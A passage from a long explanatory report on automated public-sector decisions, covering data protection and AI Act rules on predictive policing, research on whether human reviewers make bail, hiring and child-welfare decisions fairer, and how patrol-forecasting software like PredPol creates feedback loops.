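The effect on a particular person is also hard to establish. Suppose 8,000 people live in the patrolled squares and the extra patrols lead to 400 of them being stopped over a year. The effect on those 400 may be serious, but nobody knew who they would be when the software drew the map. Most of the others may notice nothing, or feel safer. A residents' lawyer could borrow a passage from the ICO's draft, which advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone if they cannot tell which people their decisions significantly affect. The force would reply that this advice concerns large numbers of decisions about individuals and is not addressed to the police.

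The lawyer could instead base the argument on a police stop, which is a decision about an identifiable person and may affect him significantly. But an officer made that decision, so it is not solely automated.

By contrast, when a person-based prediction leads officers to call at a man's home every week, the decision is about him and probably has a significant adverse effect. The only doubt is the degree of human involvement, which the SCHUFA ruling and the ICO's draft address.

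Outside policing, residents also have a right to object to the use of their personal data, though it does little for a district. Shoosmiths points out that when a public authority uses personal data for a public task, it must stop using the data of anyone who objects unless it can show compelling grounds. A resident might therefore get her records removed from a council's forecast of demand for services, but the council would still make the forecast, and her street would still get whatever services the forecast led to. The law that governs police work on crime has no equivalent right.

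### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates systems as well as decisions, so it could have covered patrol maps more easily. Article 5(1)(d), in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person or an assessment of their personality traits. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts.

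The European Commission's guidelines on the Act's bans leave place-based prediction outside Article 5(1)(d) in principle, because a forecast for an area does not assess a specific individual. A system that then rates a man as a likely burglar because he lives in a marked area would be assessing an individual and could fall under the ban. As with Article 22, the legal question is whether the software singles someone out, regardless of how heavily the area is patrolled.

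Besides its bans, the Act lists high-risk uses that are lawful under conditions, including human oversight. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Stopping a system goes beyond the usual powers of human review, but the organisation that uses the system chooses the overseers, so this oversight is not independent review.

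Area forecasts are probably not on the list. Its entries for the police are mostly about individuals, such as assessing a person's risk of offending or of becoming a victim. One entry also mentions assessing the past criminal behaviour of "natural persons or groups", and a lawyer might argue that this includes forecasts built on a neighbourhood's crime records. The argument seems weak, because the burglaries recorded in a square give little information about who committed them, and the culprits may live elsewhere. If a court accepted it, residents would be protected by Article 27 as well as Article 14. Article 27 requires public bodies that use most high-risk systems to assess beforehand which groups the system is likely to affect and how it could harm them.

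These duties do not apply yet, even to the systems on the list. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

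The Act does not cover British police forces when they use patrol software at home. It has limited effect in Northern Ireland, where it applies mainly to AI closely integrated into physical products, according to UK government guidance described in the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. It does not cover standalone software there.

### The equality duty and *Bridges*

The public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities in Great Britain, including police forces, to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups defined by protected characteristics such as race, sex, religion, age or disability. The duty applies even when a decision names no individual. A force must therefore consider how a patrol map would affect, for example, Black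 residents as a group, whether software or a committee of inspectors drew the map.

The leading case on the equality duty and police software is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal decided in August 2020. The force had mounted cameras on vans to scan the faces of passers-by and compare them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, objected that the cameras had scanned his face on two occasions, though the software had never wrongly matched him. The court upheld three of his five grounds. It held that the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, that its data protection impact assessment was deficient, and that it had breached that duty.

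The force's defence on equality relied partly on human review. When the software flagged a possible match, an officer compared the two faces before anyone approached the person. The lower court gave weight to this check, but the Court of Appeal ruled that it was not enough to meet the equality duty. The court reasoned that the duty is about what an authority considers when it adopts and runs a policy, which a check on each match does not address. It added that people also make mistakes in identifying faces, as judges regularly warn juries.

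The court faulted the force for never trying to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased, and the court did not find that it was. The manufacturer regarded its training data as a trade secret. The court found that understandable but held that it did not relieve the force of its duty, which the force could not delegate.

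The reasoning applies well to a patrol map. A force could not meet the duty just by showing that a sergeant may override the software. It would have to ask whether the forecasts send officers disproportionately to places where people of one race live, and look for evidence, perhaps by comparing how often stops find nothing in different districts. The ruling does not require independent review, because a force may do this work itself. But a force that cannot inspect a supplier's software may struggle to meet the duty without outside help.

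Address and poverty are not protected characteristics, so the duty does little for a poor district whose residents otherwise resemble the rest of the city. The duty also governs how an authority reaches a decision and leaves the decision itself to the authority. Suppose a police force establishes that its extra patrols prevent 60 burglaries a year but lead to 300 stops, mostly of young Black men, that find nothing. It can have due regard to that finding and keep the patrols. It would then have to justify them under the separate ban on indirect discrimination, by showing that they are a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, and a court would judge whether they are.

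A court would do so only if someone sued. Judicial review is the usual way to enforce the equality duty, and a claimant must seek it promptly and normally within three months of the decision. Bridges could see the vans, and the force had publicised its use of them. Residents who notice more patrol cars on their street may not learn for years that the police used software to decide where to send the cars.

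## Are decisions fairer when a person makes or checks them?

Laws that promise human review are based on the assumption that a person will make an automated decision fairer, or at least no less fair. Research on bail, hiring, lending and child protection supports this assumption only in some circumstances. People who decide alone have done worse than software in some settings and better in others. People who check software have often failed to correct its bias or added their own, although some have caught serious errors.

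"Fairer" can mean two things in this research. Some studies count mistakes, such as releasing a defendant who then misses court. Others compare how often people from different groups get a job, a loan or release from jail. A recruiter who contacts men and women equally often may still overlook the best candidates, so a good result on one measure does not guarantee one on the other.

### People alone and software alone

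After an arrest in New York City, a judge may have to decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. State law required judges to consider the risk that the defendant would miss court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues (2018) trained software to predict this risk from records of arrests in the city between 2008 and 2013, and asked whether it would have chosen better than the judges.

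Courts record whether released defendants come back, but nobody knows what the jailed ones would have done. The researchers could get around this because some judges released far more people than others who saw similar cases. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the software pick the riskiest to jail, until as many were jailed as under a strict judge. Then they compared how many of the remaining defendants had missed court with how many of those released by strict judges had.

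In this simulation, software could have cut missed court dates by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or jailed up to about 42% fewer people without more missed dates. It could have done so while reducing racial disparities in jailing. The data are now old and no court handed its decisions to the software, but the study is still among the strongest evidence that software can be fairer than officials. Green cites it for that point but adds that the algorithms governments use tend to be full of errors and biases, so a good result from a research team's model does not show that the product a court buys will work as well.

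Evidence from Danish recruitment suggests the opposite. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Since 2023, software has offered recruiters a list of 100 candidates at the start of each job, which they can look through before doing their own search, or skip. Over 27 months, recruiters looked at the list for 37,070 jobs and skipped it for 21,695.

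Kaya and Bogers measured fairness by dividing the share of available women whom the recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted. If recruiters contact 20 of every 1,000 men and 16 of every 1,000 women, the ratio is 0.8. Equal treatment gives a ratio of 1, and American hiring guidelines use 0.8 as a rough minimum. To judge the software alone, the researchers calculated what the ratio would have been if Jobindex had contacted the same number of candidates as the recruiter did, but taken them from the top of the list.

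| How Jobindex chose the candidates | Women's contact rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiter alone, after skipping the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiter and software together | 0.85 |
| Of these, candidates from the software's list | 0.79 |
| Of these, candidates the recruiter found after seeing the list | 0.88 |

Women did worse than men in every row, and worst with the software alone. The software was trained on candidates' replies to recruiters who had contacted them, and Kaya and Bogers suspect that it picked up a bias from the years when recruiters could still see names and photos. Jobindex has since hidden these, along with gender and date of birth, so the recruiters in the study saw less that could bias them than most recruiters do. Kaya and Bogers cite experiments in which recruiters rated identical CVs differently depending on the applicant's name, and a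 study of another platform where recruiters sent people from immigrant and minority backgrounds 4–19% fewer messages.

The New York and Danish findings are compatible because the software learned from different kinds of data. The bail software learned from something the defendants did, which a clerk recorded regardless of what the judge thought of them, while the Jobindex software learned only from people whom recruiters had already chosen to contact. Software trained on human choices can inherit their bias, but removing the software does not remove the bias from the people who made those choices. Police commanders, for example, sent patrols unequally long before they had crime forecasts.

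Overall ratios also do not show the large differences between occupations. Women make up 64% of the childcare CVs at Jobindex, yet recruiters contacted them at 0.73 times the rate of men. Men had the advantage in 74 of the 87 job categories. The more equal lists did not appear to contain weaker candidates, since the people on them were no less likely to reply that the job interested them, but Jobindex does not learn whom the employers eventually hire.

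### Recruiters and bankers who check the software

The Danish recruiters did best when they used the software as well as their own searches. Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination is more than the sum of its parts. That may overstate the benefit, because Jobindex let recruiters decide for each job whether to look at the software's list, and they often based that choice on the industry and how difficult the job seemed.

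Much of the advantage of combining software and recruiters may come from the kind of job. The top of the software's list had a ratio of 0.71 in jobs where recruiters looked at the list and 0.70 in all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 in the jobs where they skipped it. The software's lists were therefore about 0.03 closer to equal in the checked jobs before any recruiter acted, while the recruiters' final choices were only about 0.04 closer.

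Comparing candidates within the checked jobs avoids this problem. If recruiters had contacted the candidates at the top of the list, the ratio would have been 0.71, but the candidates they chose from the list had a ratio of 0.79. The recruiters corrected some of the software's bias without seeing anyone's gender. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers measured contacts, so their study cannot show whether more women got jobs.

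The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, got a much less encouraging result from an experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to serve as applicants whose performance they could measure. Each applicant did two tasks. In the task representing a job, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. In the task representing a loan, they received 100 tokens, which grew to 300, and could repay any amount from 0 to 300. On average, they got 61 sums right and repaid 108 tokens.

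The researchers then used these results to train two versions of recommendation software for each task. The "fair" version used age, education, income and an "interview" score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" version also used gender and nationality. It gave men much better grades than women and Germans somewhat better grades than Italians.

Finally, each professional made twelve choices between two applicants. One group of 474 saw the fair software's grades, another of 477 saw the generic software's, and a third of 460 had no software. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned more if the borrower had repaid more. The researchers described the software to the groups that used it, and told those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

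Few of the professionals seem to have relied on either version of the software. When it graded one applicant two steps above the other, the widest gap possible, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair software no more often than the generic one, although the researchers had predicted before the experiment that they would.

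This cost them money. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the full report on the experiment, compare what the professionals achieved with what they would have achieved by following every recommendation:

| | Tokens repaid per 100 lent | Sums done by the person hired |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Generic software, actual choices | 109.8 | 59.9 |
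| Generic software, if always followed | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Fair software, actual choices | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Fair software, if always followed | 114.9 | 61.2 |

The professionals who worked alone did no better than if they had picked at random, and having software did not help them. The gains from always following the software are probably exaggerated, because the researchers tested it only on the same 528 people it was trained on. They acknowledge that they may have overestimated how well it would work with other people.

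The discrimination results matter more for human review. Working alone, the professionals slightly favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair software, the gender difference disappeared, but German professionals kept favouring German applicants. With the generic software, the professionals chose Italians less often. The two accounts of the experiment differ on how the generic software affected gender preferences. The conference paper reports that it turned the preference for women into a preference for men, while the report's detailed analysis finds this reversal only among male professionals and a smaller preference for women overall.

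People who mostly ignored the software still absorbed its bias, because a small influence is enough if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose 1,000 employers each choose between a German and an Italian who are equally qualified, and the software always recommends the German. If the employers follow it 55% of the time, 550 Germans and 450 Italians get jobs, even though each employer could honestly say that she made up her own mind.

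Professionals who had told the researchers before the task that they preferred men or Germans were also more likely to choose them. These preferences had about the same effect in all three groups. That is partly reassuring, since some researchers had feared that people would use fair software as a baseline and then adjust it more precisely towards the applicants they liked. But it also means that human review did not make people less biased, and that fair software did not stop them from acting on their bias.

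Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software even when it does well. They contrast this with automation bias, though the two often coexist in the same person. The earlier research they review suggests that people follow software selectively, when it agrees with what they already believe. In the experiment, the software that gave men higher grades influenced men more than women.

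The experiment was artificial, because the professionals saw six facts about each person, whereas real recruiters meet candidates and read their CVs. The researchers also deliberately limited the software to facts the professionals could see, so the reviewers had no extra information to correct it with. The results show how people behave when they can add only their own judgement. People may also be more willing to follow today's language models, which can write a persuasive case for a candidate. Kaya and Bogers cite a 2025 study by Wilson and colleagues in which biased hiring recommendations from language models changed what people decided.

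Outside a laboratory, it is often hard to tell whether a reviewer has given in to automation bias. Gaudeul and colleagues could find the right answers by counting sums, but an employer has no such list. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises this difficulty about hiring under the EU's AI Act. To protect candidates' rights, a reviewer must apply discrimination law and not just the developer's statistical definition of fairness. Courts have interpreted that law according to context. Without an agreed fair outcome, it is hard to prove that the software led the reviewer away from it.

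### Judges who override recommendations

Bail judges offer a better test, because they make real decisions and courts later record what released defendants did. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges who can override software recommendations. An override could use valuable information that the software missed, or it could reintroduce the mistakes and prejudices that the software was supposed to reduce.

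The researchers compared each judge with the software at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or got into trouble if the software had chosen which 70% to release. This kept lenient judges from looking worse merely because they released more people. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, misconduct before trial was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges on average, or about 24 more people breaking the rules for every 1,000 released.

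About 90% of the judges did worse than the software when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the software on both accuracy and fairness. Banning overrides would therefore improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges. At Jobindex, by contrast, differences between recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in gender fairness. Kaya and Bogers suggest that this is because the recruiters all use the same search system.

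Recommendations also affect judges who could ignore them. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. When the software recommended leniency, judges were 30–40% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to recommendations changing the consequences judges face for their decisions. Presumably a judge who releases someone on the software's advice can point to that advice if the person commits a crime. If so, a judge may follow a recommendation without believing that the software is more accurate than she is, and teaching her about its error rate would not remove that incentive.

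Human review can introduce unequal treatment. Green cites several studies in which American judges overrode software recommendations in order to detain people, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while there were gains in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing. The combination tended to beat both people and AI alone when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

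Most of these experiments measured performance, not fairness between groups, but the finding fits the field studies. The Danish recruiters were fairer than the software, and using both may have been fairer still. The bail software was more accurate than most judges, and their overrides made decisions worse. This is a problem for the usual case for human review, because governments typically buy software when they believe it is more accurate than their staff, which is when review by those staff is least likely to help.

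### Green's two criticisms of human review policies

Green's survey shows how much policymakers rely on review that they have not tested. He sorts the 41 policies by the role they give people. Twenty, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. Ten of these concern American risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare, whose developers and users cite staff overrides as a protection against mistakes. The remaining seven, including a Washington State law on government use of facial recognition, call for "meaningful" human input.

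His first criticism is that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. Restrictions on solely automated decisions miss most of the controversial cases, because a person usually approves high-stakes government decisions. These restrictions may even encourage an agency to add a token reviewer to avoid them.

Policies that rely on discretion assume that officials will use it well. Green's evidence against this includes research on automation bias in many fields, which distinguishes two kinds of error. People fail to act because the system gave no warning, or they follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. London police made the second kind of error when they used live facial recognition. They judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate, even though their job was to check the matches and they did not have to follow the system.

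Better software may make the problem worse. Kaya and Bogers describe experiments by Dell'Acqua (2022) on recruiters who "fall asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, and when they had higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced ones. Finding mistakes often gives a person a reason to keep looking, but someone who finds one every few months will probably stop, just when the remaining mistakes are hardest to spot.

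Policies that demand "meaningful" input come closer to addressing the problem, but Green objects that none of them defines the word. He finds three common elements: the reviewer must be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information. Judges can already disagree, but most use that power badly. In some experiments, explanations made people trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong. Weighing all the relevant information is difficult because software changes what people pay attention to. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight compared with other considerations.

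Regulators have since tried to define meaningful review. The ICO's draft criteria cover the reviewer's power, training and information. The EDPS goes further and defines it as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. This answers Green's complaint about vagueness but sets a demanding test. An office could meet most of the ICO's criteria by writing a good procedure, but it could meet the EDPS definition only if its reviewers improved the decisions, and it would have to measure the results to find out.

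Green's second criticism is that human review makes bad software look acceptable. A legislature that would not let an unreliable program decide alone may allow it once a person can override it. If reviewers rarely catch the errors, the public gets an unreliable program and a false sense of security. Green thinks an agency that expects many overrides should improve the software or stop using it. He also objects to guidance that treats frequent agreement with software as a sign of rubber-stamping, because reviewers who feel they must disagree more often may not disagree in the right cases.

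Human review also shifts blame onto the people who use a system. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong, in the first known American case of its kind. The three companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more carefully, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

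The two criticisms are partly independent. As Green says, if reviewers became much better at catching errors, people would have good reason to feel more secure, but managers could still blame junior staff for the errors that remained. His first criticism is more open to doubt because it generalises from studies in which reviewers often had little training and no information beyond what the software used. He concedes that nobody yet knows how far better design could improve human review, and he mentions one evaluation in which staff did much better.

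### Child welfare staff who caught the errors

The exception comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child protection hotline decide which reports to investigate. A tool uses government records to score each report on how likely the authorities are to remove the children from their home within two years. Staff see the score but do not have to follow it.

After the county introduced the tool, a technical fault caused it to show some staff the wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault as a natural test of human review. They worked out what each score should have been, then checked whether staff were more likely to depart from the tool when its score was wrong.

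Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova report that staff decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after the county introduced it, so the staff were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a recommendation based on a wrong score, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

This study is good evidence against the claim that people cannot catch software's mistakes, because the cases were real and the staff did not know that anyone would test them. But the staff still followed some of the wrong scores, and a fault that produces a strange score is easier to notice than a slight bias across thousands of scores. The study also compares decisions with correct scores, which are themselves imperfect predictions, so it cannot show how many children were safer as a result.

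Green treats the Allegheny finding as an exception to a large body of evidence. The finding may also show what reviewers can do under better conditions than those in most experiments.

### When checking helps

Reviewers need time, but time alone isn't enough. At Jobindex, the ratio between women and men among candidates from the software's list improved from 0.65 for those whose summaries the recruiter saw to 0.74 for those whose CVs she opened and 0.79 for those she contacted. In busy periods, Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each job, and Kaya and Bogers think this may explain why fairness varied from month to month. But the professionals in the Commission's experiment said they cared more about being correct than being fast, and still chose no better than chance.

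Reviewers also need the authority to change a result, but most bail judges have full authority and use it in ways that make decisions worse. Formal power may also be hard to use. After the experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A recruiter who thinks the company prefers young men may let a biased recommendation through even without automation bias. In Allegheny County, staff had to give written reasons and get approval for an override, yet they still corrected wrong scores. Such requirements may discourage careless overrides without stopping justified ones, although Green says researchers still need to test this.

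Much of the difference between the studies is probably due to whether reviewers had information that the software lacked. The hotline staff in Allegheny could compare the caller's account of what they had seen or heard with a score calculated from old records. The person who cleared Catherine Taylor also looked beyond the software's result. The professionals in the Commission's experiment had only the facts that the software had used. If a reviewer has only the same facts as accurate software, she will usually be wrong when she disagrees with it.

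It also matters when a housing officer sees the software's recommendation. Green points to experiments in which the combined result improved when people made a preliminary decision before seeing the software's suggestion. An officer could read the claimant's letter, write down a provisional answer and only then open the recommendation. If the two differed, she would have a reason to look again. This takes longer than checking a recommendation, so offices that adopted software to save time may resist it.

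Feedback on errors is the condition that organisations most often neglect. A bail judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but she will never hear that someone she jailed would have come to court, so experience can only teach her to be stricter. The bankers and recruiters in the Commission's experiment complained that nobody told them whether their decisions were right. They also had little insight into their own behaviour, as those who said they had relied on the software were no more likely than the others to have followed it.

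The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Someone has to collect that data across many cases, because a single choice rarely reveals bias or skill. Angelova and colleagues had to compare results over many defendants to identify the judges whose overrides improved on the software, and a court that never makes this comparison can't know which of its judges to trust with an override.

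## How do automated systems decide where police patrol, and who bears the cost?

Patrol software divides a city into small squares, scores each one from past crime records, and gives officers a daily list of the highest-scoring squares. People who live in those squares get whatever protection the patrols bring, and they are also the ones officers stop and arrest. In some trials, software of this kind has forecast thefts and burglaries better than police analysts did. But it is also prone to feedback loops, especially when many of the records come from officers' own patrols.

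### From crime reports to a patrol list

The best-documented program is PredPol, which its makers renamed Geolitica in 2021. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes how it worked in the Los Angeles Police Department.

In Los Angeles, the program used reports of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, which together made up 55% of reported crime. The police computer sent it the date, time, type and address of each new report. The program divided each police division into squares 150 metres wide, about the size of a city block.

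At four o'clock every morning, it scored every square with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes and their aftershocks:

score = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of θω·e^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here μ is the square's usual crime rate, estimated from the previous 365 days. Each crime also raises the score for a while, because burglars often return to a place where they have succeeded. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is how fast the effect fades.

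Suppose a square's score is its usual number of burglaries a day, plus 0.01 for each past burglary, and that each addition shrinks by a tenth every day. One square averages 0.02 burglaries a day, or about seven a year, and had its last one ten days ago, so it scores about 0.023. A second square averages half as many but had three burglaries yesterday, so it scores 0.037 and ranks higher. If neither has another burglary, the first will move back ahead within a month.

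The software mapped the top 20 squares, usually once for each twelve-hour shift, and commanders handed out printed copies at roll call. The 20 squares covered between 0.4% and 1.3% of a division's land. Officers were told to "get in the box" whenever they had time, and the average visit lasted 20 minutes. They chose what to do there, and some teams preferred to enforce the law on minor offences while others preferred to talk to residents. A teenager's chance of an empty stop therefore depended on which team came as well as on the map.

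People made several choices before the software scored anything. Mohler and colleagues say that they chose the 365-day period subjectively and sized the squares to match the blocks in one division. Somebody also decided to forecast thefts rather than crimes such as fraud or assault. Different choices would have sent the cars to different streets, so these were group-level decisions, even though no commander would have seen them as choices between neighbourhoods.

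### How a feedback loop starts

Suppose two districts, A and B, have the same amount of crime. By chance, the police have recorded 11 offences in A and 10 in B. The only patrol always goes to the district with the higher count and records one offence a day wherever it goes. After 30 days, the records show 41 offences in A and 10 in B.

| How the patrol works | Offences recorded in A after 30 days | Offences recorded in B | A's share |
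|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the higher count | 41 | 10 | 80% |
| Alternates between districts | 26 | 25 | 51% |
| Always goes to the higher count, while victims in each district also report one offence a day | 71 | 40 | 64% |

A commander who checked the forecasts against the first row would find them correct every day. The officers may have done nothing improper, and every recorded offence may be real. The records are wrong only when used to compare the districts, because nobody was looking for offences in B.

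The last row has a smaller imbalance because victims report burglaries wherever the patrol is. The risk of imbalance therefore depends on what share of a force's records comes from its own patrols. For drug possession, most records come from patrols, since there is usually no victim to report it.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) used drug offences to test how far police records can skew the software's results. They chose drug offences because public health surveys ask people about drug use, whether or not the police know of it, while nobody has a full list of the burglaries in a city. They combined a 2011 national survey with a simulated population that matched the demographics of Oakland, California, to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city.

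Lum and Isaac estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests in 2010 were not. Two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records to see which squares on the map it would have picked for patrols on each day of 2011. Black residents would have come under targeted patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at roughly the same rate. PredPol's founders had called their method race-neutral because it used only the type, place and time of past crimes, but in Oakland the place alone was enough to reproduce the pattern of earlier policing.

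In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime in any square the algorithm sent them to, and they fed those extra crimes back into the algorithm. The gap between its forecasts for targeted squares and for the rest of the city kept widening.

The Oakland police were not using the software, and PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Lum replied to this objection and others in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). She explained that the study used drug crime because a second source of data existed, and that any records that over-represent some places would cause the same problem. Critics also pointed out that people do not always take drugs at home, where the estimates placed them. Lum answered that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, that most drug use seems to happen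 indoors, and that the feedback simulation would work even if the estimates were wrong.

She defends the mechanism well in her replies, but she does not show how large its effect is for other crimes. Oakland's drug records are probably close to the worst case because they depend heavily on where officers look.

### Offences that police find and offences that victims report

A feedback loop can develop even under a less extreme rule than sending every car to a district because it had one more offence on record, which no real force would do. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved this with a mathematical model.

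The model is an urn that contains one ball for each recorded offence, red for district A and black for district B. Each day a commander draws a ball at random, sends the patrol to the district of that colour, and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds an offence, she adds another ball of the same colour. With 11 red balls and 10 black ones, the patrol would at first go to A on only about 52% of days.

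The chance that the next offence on record comes from A is

n(A)·λ(A) / [n(A)·λ(A) + n(B)·λ(B)]

where n is the number of offences already on record in a district and λ is the chance that a patrol there finds one. To learn the true pattern, the commander would need λ(A) / [λ(A) + λ(B)]. The counts distort the answer because they reflect where earlier patrols went.

If districts A and B have equal crime, patrols in the urn model still settle into a split that depends on the starting balls and on luck in the early draws, so the split doesn't reflect the equal crime rates. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding an offence in A and an 11% chance in B, practically every patrol eventually goes to B.

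Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding records. If police patrol district A on 90 days out of 100 and district B on the other 10, and find an offence on every second visit, the records will show 45 offences in A and 5 in B. The correction discards each record with a probability equal to its district's share of patrols, so it drops about nine-tenths of A's records and one-tenth of B's. About 4.5 remain in each, which correctly implies that offences are equally common in both districts. Keeping every record but giving less weight to those from heavily patrolled places would produce the same result, and a police force might find that easier to defend than deleting evidence of crime.

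The correction applies only to offences that police find themselves. Victims' reports do not depend on where police patrol, so they need no discount, and they reduce the distortion. Ensign and colleagues tested this with the Oakland data, comparing the two districts with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the one with the most should have received 56.7% of the patrols. When the urn model used only offences that police had found, it ended up sending every patrol to that district. If victims' reports carry half the weight, the researchers' formula gives about 60%, a few points too high.

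A few points matter much less than a runaway loop, so a force that relies mainly on victims' reports has a fair but incomplete defence. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol itself, it still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported offences, until they filtered the records. Their model also assumes that victims everywhere report crime at the rate it happens, and they warn that the correction may fail if this is untrue. The assumption is untrue in the United States, where only 41% of victims of violent crime told the police, and white victims were less likely to do so than Black or Hispanic victims, according to a 2019 government report cited in The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023).

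Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, accept that reported crime could also produce a feedback loop, but they say it would send police towards people who are calling for help. That makes the loop easier to justify, but a woman who reports a burglary may not want the police to stop her son on his way home.

To make the correction, a force would have to know which offences its officers had found and where they had patrolled. Many forces do not seem to keep or share these records. The Markup, an American news outlet that investigates technology, asked 38 police departments for data on whether officers had visited the squares on their lists. Only Plainfield, New Jersey, provided enough data to analyse, and its crime reports did not show whether an officer or a member of the public had reported the crime.

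### Software against analysts in Los Angeles

Mohler and colleagues tested the software in three Los Angeles divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. On each of 510 days, the software and a police analyst separately chose squares to patrol, and a random draw decided whose map the officers used. The officers did not know there were two kinds of map. The trial therefore compared patrols directed by software with patrols directed by an analyst, with the same officers doing both.

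The researchers also ran tests in two districts of Kent, in England, where officers did not see either map. They measured accuracy as the share of crimes that fell inside the chosen squares:

| Where | Software | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Three Los Angeles divisions, with patrols | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Maidstone, Kent, without patrols | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent, without patrols | 6.8% | 4.0% |

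The software did better than the analysts everywhere and saved them up to four hours of work a day. Analysts also sent police where they were not needed, since 8% to 19% of the squares they chose, depending on the area, had no crime during the whole experiment. But the software still missed about 96% of the target crimes in Los Angeles, which is unsurprising because the squares covered so little land.

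The evidence that the patrols reduced crime is weaker. Mohler and colleagues report that patrols in the software's squares reduced crime by 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes per division per week, compared with no directed patrols. They had no days without directed patrols, so they estimated the effect from daily differences in how long officers spent in the squares. Each additional 1,000 minutes there was associated with about one fewer crime. But officers visited the squares when they had time to spare, and they have more time on quiet days, so some of the apparent effect may be less crime leading to more patrolling.

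For the analysts' maps, the equivalent fall was 3.5%, which could have been due to chance. Brantingham and colleagues later acknowledged that this does not prove the software worked better, because both estimates were too imprecise. Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol, and three of their co-authors on the 2015 paper sat on its advisory board.

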